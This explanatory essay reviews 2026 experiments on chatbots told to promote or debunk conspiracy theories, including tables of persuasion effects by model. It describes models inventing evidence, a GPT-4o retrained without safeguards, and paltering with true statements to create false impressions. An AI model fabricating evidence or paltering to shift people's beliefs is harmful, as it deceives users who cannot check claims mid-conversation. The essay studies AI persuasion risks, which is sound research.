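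Dollman proposes a "CalibrationBot" that would reason with people towards the probability the evidence supports, even if that meant raising their confidence. The website already has a model rate each claim's plausibility, but as far as Dollman could tell, it uses the rating only to show visitors how their change in belief compares with other people's. A CalibrationBot would still put the safeguard in the chatbot, and it would work only as well as the model's plausibility ratings, which are likely to be least reliable for plots nobody has yet exposed.

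### Chatbots told to promote conspiracy theories

To find out whether listeners resist bad arguments, researchers need a chatbot that makes such arguments. In their 2026 work on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. They chose uncertain people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare persuasion in the two directions.

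Software then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that engineers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The third experiment used the standard version with a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

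| Chatbot | Participants | Rise in belief, bunking | Fall in belief, debunking | False claims, bunking / debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

The last column covers specific factual claims that supported the chatbot's side, as rated by another AI model with access to the web.

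Without the truth constraint, the chatbot promoted theories about as well as it debunked them. Unlike the 2024 check, these experiments were large enough for a null result to be informative. The confidence intervals rule out an advantage for debunking of more than about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

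Participants would not have realised from their own impressions that they were being misled. In the first experiment, people rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. One person in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

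Costello and colleagues conclude that there was "no inherent average persuasive advantage for debunking conspiracies over promoting belief". They describe AI persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people cannot check claims mid-conversation. In the latest version of *Just the facts*, debunking lowered belief by 10.9 points with evidence but only 3.8 points without it. People seem to want evidence before they change their minds, but invented evidence can persuade them just as well as real evidence.

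### Misleading people with accurate statements

The truth constraint cut the bunking effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of bunking dialogues in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those dialogues.

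GPT-4 Turbo may have done the same thing in reverse with MK Ultra in 2024, arguing the opposite of its instructed position because of the facts, and the listener's belief may have followed what it actually said. This explanation doesn't require any skill on the listener's part, and the 2026 result makes it more plausible.

Even when the truth-constrained chatbot did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's persuasive effect. But it still raised belief, with few false claims. The researchers attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or place true claims side by side so that they hinted at something false. For example, a chatbot could say that in 1962 US military chiefs proposed staging attacks, and that intelligence officials warned about Osama bin Laden in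 August 2001. Both statements are true, but neither is evidence that the government carried out the attacks of 11 September.

Bunking also raised belief in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. So an argument can be unfair as a whole even if a fact-checker approves every sentence, as one very nearly did in the 2024 study.

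The third experiment's results need some caution because the researchers did not preregister it separately and call the results exploratory. They also recruited its participants separately, and their average age was 48, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. The estimated effect of the truth constraint therefore comes from comparing different groups of people. Age probably does not explain the effect, because debunking worked about equally well in all three groups and age did not reliably predict how far people moved. The comparison between bunking and debunking within the third experiment was randomized and shows a clear gap, although the gap shrinks to 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 6.12) when the researchers compare only conversations in which the chatbot was willing to promote the theory.

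The fourth experiment gives better evidence about where the safeguard lies, because it randomly assigned each of its 1,272 participants to one of four models. All four models were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief, told to promote | Change in belief, told to debunk | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 | 82.1% |
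| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | -14.0 | not given separately | 3.6% |

When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. People drawn at random from the same pool became more or less convinced of a conspiracy theory depending on which company's model they talked to. If listeners had been good at rejecting false arguments, the choice of model would have mattered much less.

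Chatbots could also reverse the effect of bunking. In the first two experiments, participants who had talked to a bunking chatbot read a notice that it might have lied, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to slightly below where it had started. The person who had become 99% confident about chemical spraying finished at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking chatbot also had a corrective conversation, but it did not reverse the debunking.

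It is encouraging that participants could be corrected, but this isn't evidence that people can protect themselves. The participants changed their minds after a warning and another persuasive conversation, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually get neither.

### Signs of resistance in the listener

Some results suggest listeners have defences. In the first 2026 experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking group. The averages were similar because bunking produced more small changes. It may be easier to make someone wonder about a false theory than to make them fully believe it.

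People were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Bunking raised it by less than 9 points even with the two models best at promoting theories, and neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people worry about spreading something false. But people may also worry about looking like conspiracy theorists, which would make them equally reluctant to post about a real plot.

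Experiments on other topics give mixed evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong and followed it 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

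The questions were hard, and people in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right when choosing between two answers, so the participants had little knowledge to help them resist. However, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage when people were already very confident in their position. This matters for the 2024 check because its participants typically started out confident, while the 2026 conspiracy experiments deliberately recruited people who were unsure. Someone who has read about MK Ultra for years might well recognize a chatbot's denial of it as false.

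*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that participants somewhat resisted wrong answers, moving towards a language model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. On questions the model got wrong, participants were more accurate if they had seen arguments for both possible answers, although this analysis was exploratory. Listeners in a debunking dialogue don't get this help because they hear only one side.

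People also don't necessarily learn to judge claims from talking to an accurate chatbot, as the 2025 paper *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* reports. A person who has had one honest debunking dialogue may therefore be no better prepared for a dishonest one.

### A test that would decide

The 2026 conspiracy experiments don't settle whether a chatbot can talk people out of true conspiracies, because they used conspiracy theories as stand-ins for falsehoods. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. If that 2% applies to the whole sample, about 80 people named a true conspiracy, and about 40 of them talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Costello and colleagues report no separate result for these people. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the question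 directly. Jones and colleagues came closest, using right and wrong answers to reasoning questions.

A decisive experiment would have some participants discuss a true conspiracy and others a false one, with the chatbot arguing for the conspiracy in half of each group and against it in the other half. Both factors need to vary because a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory has advantages unrelated to truth. It tells people things they have not heard before, and it seems to be on their side. In the 2026 experiments, the false position nearly always had these advantages, which may have hidden some real resistance to falsehood among participants.

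The researchers would need two kinds of chatbot. The first would have ordinary safeguards and the usual instruction, to show whether it argues against a true conspiracy at all. The second would have its safeguards removed, so that it argued its assigned side almost every time. If people kept believing in MK Ultra after talking to the second chatbot, the safeguard would lie at least partly in the listener. If they kept believing only after talking to the first, the safeguard would lie in the chatbot. Participants would also need a corrective conversation at the end.

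The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose belief ratings have a standard deviation of 22 points, close to what the interval in Study 2 of the 2024 article implies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point fall in belief, compared with a neutral conversation, researchers would need this many people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² ÷ 12² ≈ 53

If participants named their own theories and only 1.2% named a true one, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,800 believers to get the 106 people needed for two groups. They should therefore assign the topics and choose true conspiracies that many people have heard of but few know well. This would also avoid the problem that people who name true conspiracies may differ from everyone else.

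Showing that belief has *not* meaningfully changed takes more people, because the confidence interval must be narrow enough to rule out any change that matters. If researchers treated a change of less than 5 points as negligible, and the real change was zero, they would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger change. Each of the first three 2026 experiments had at least about 400 people per group.
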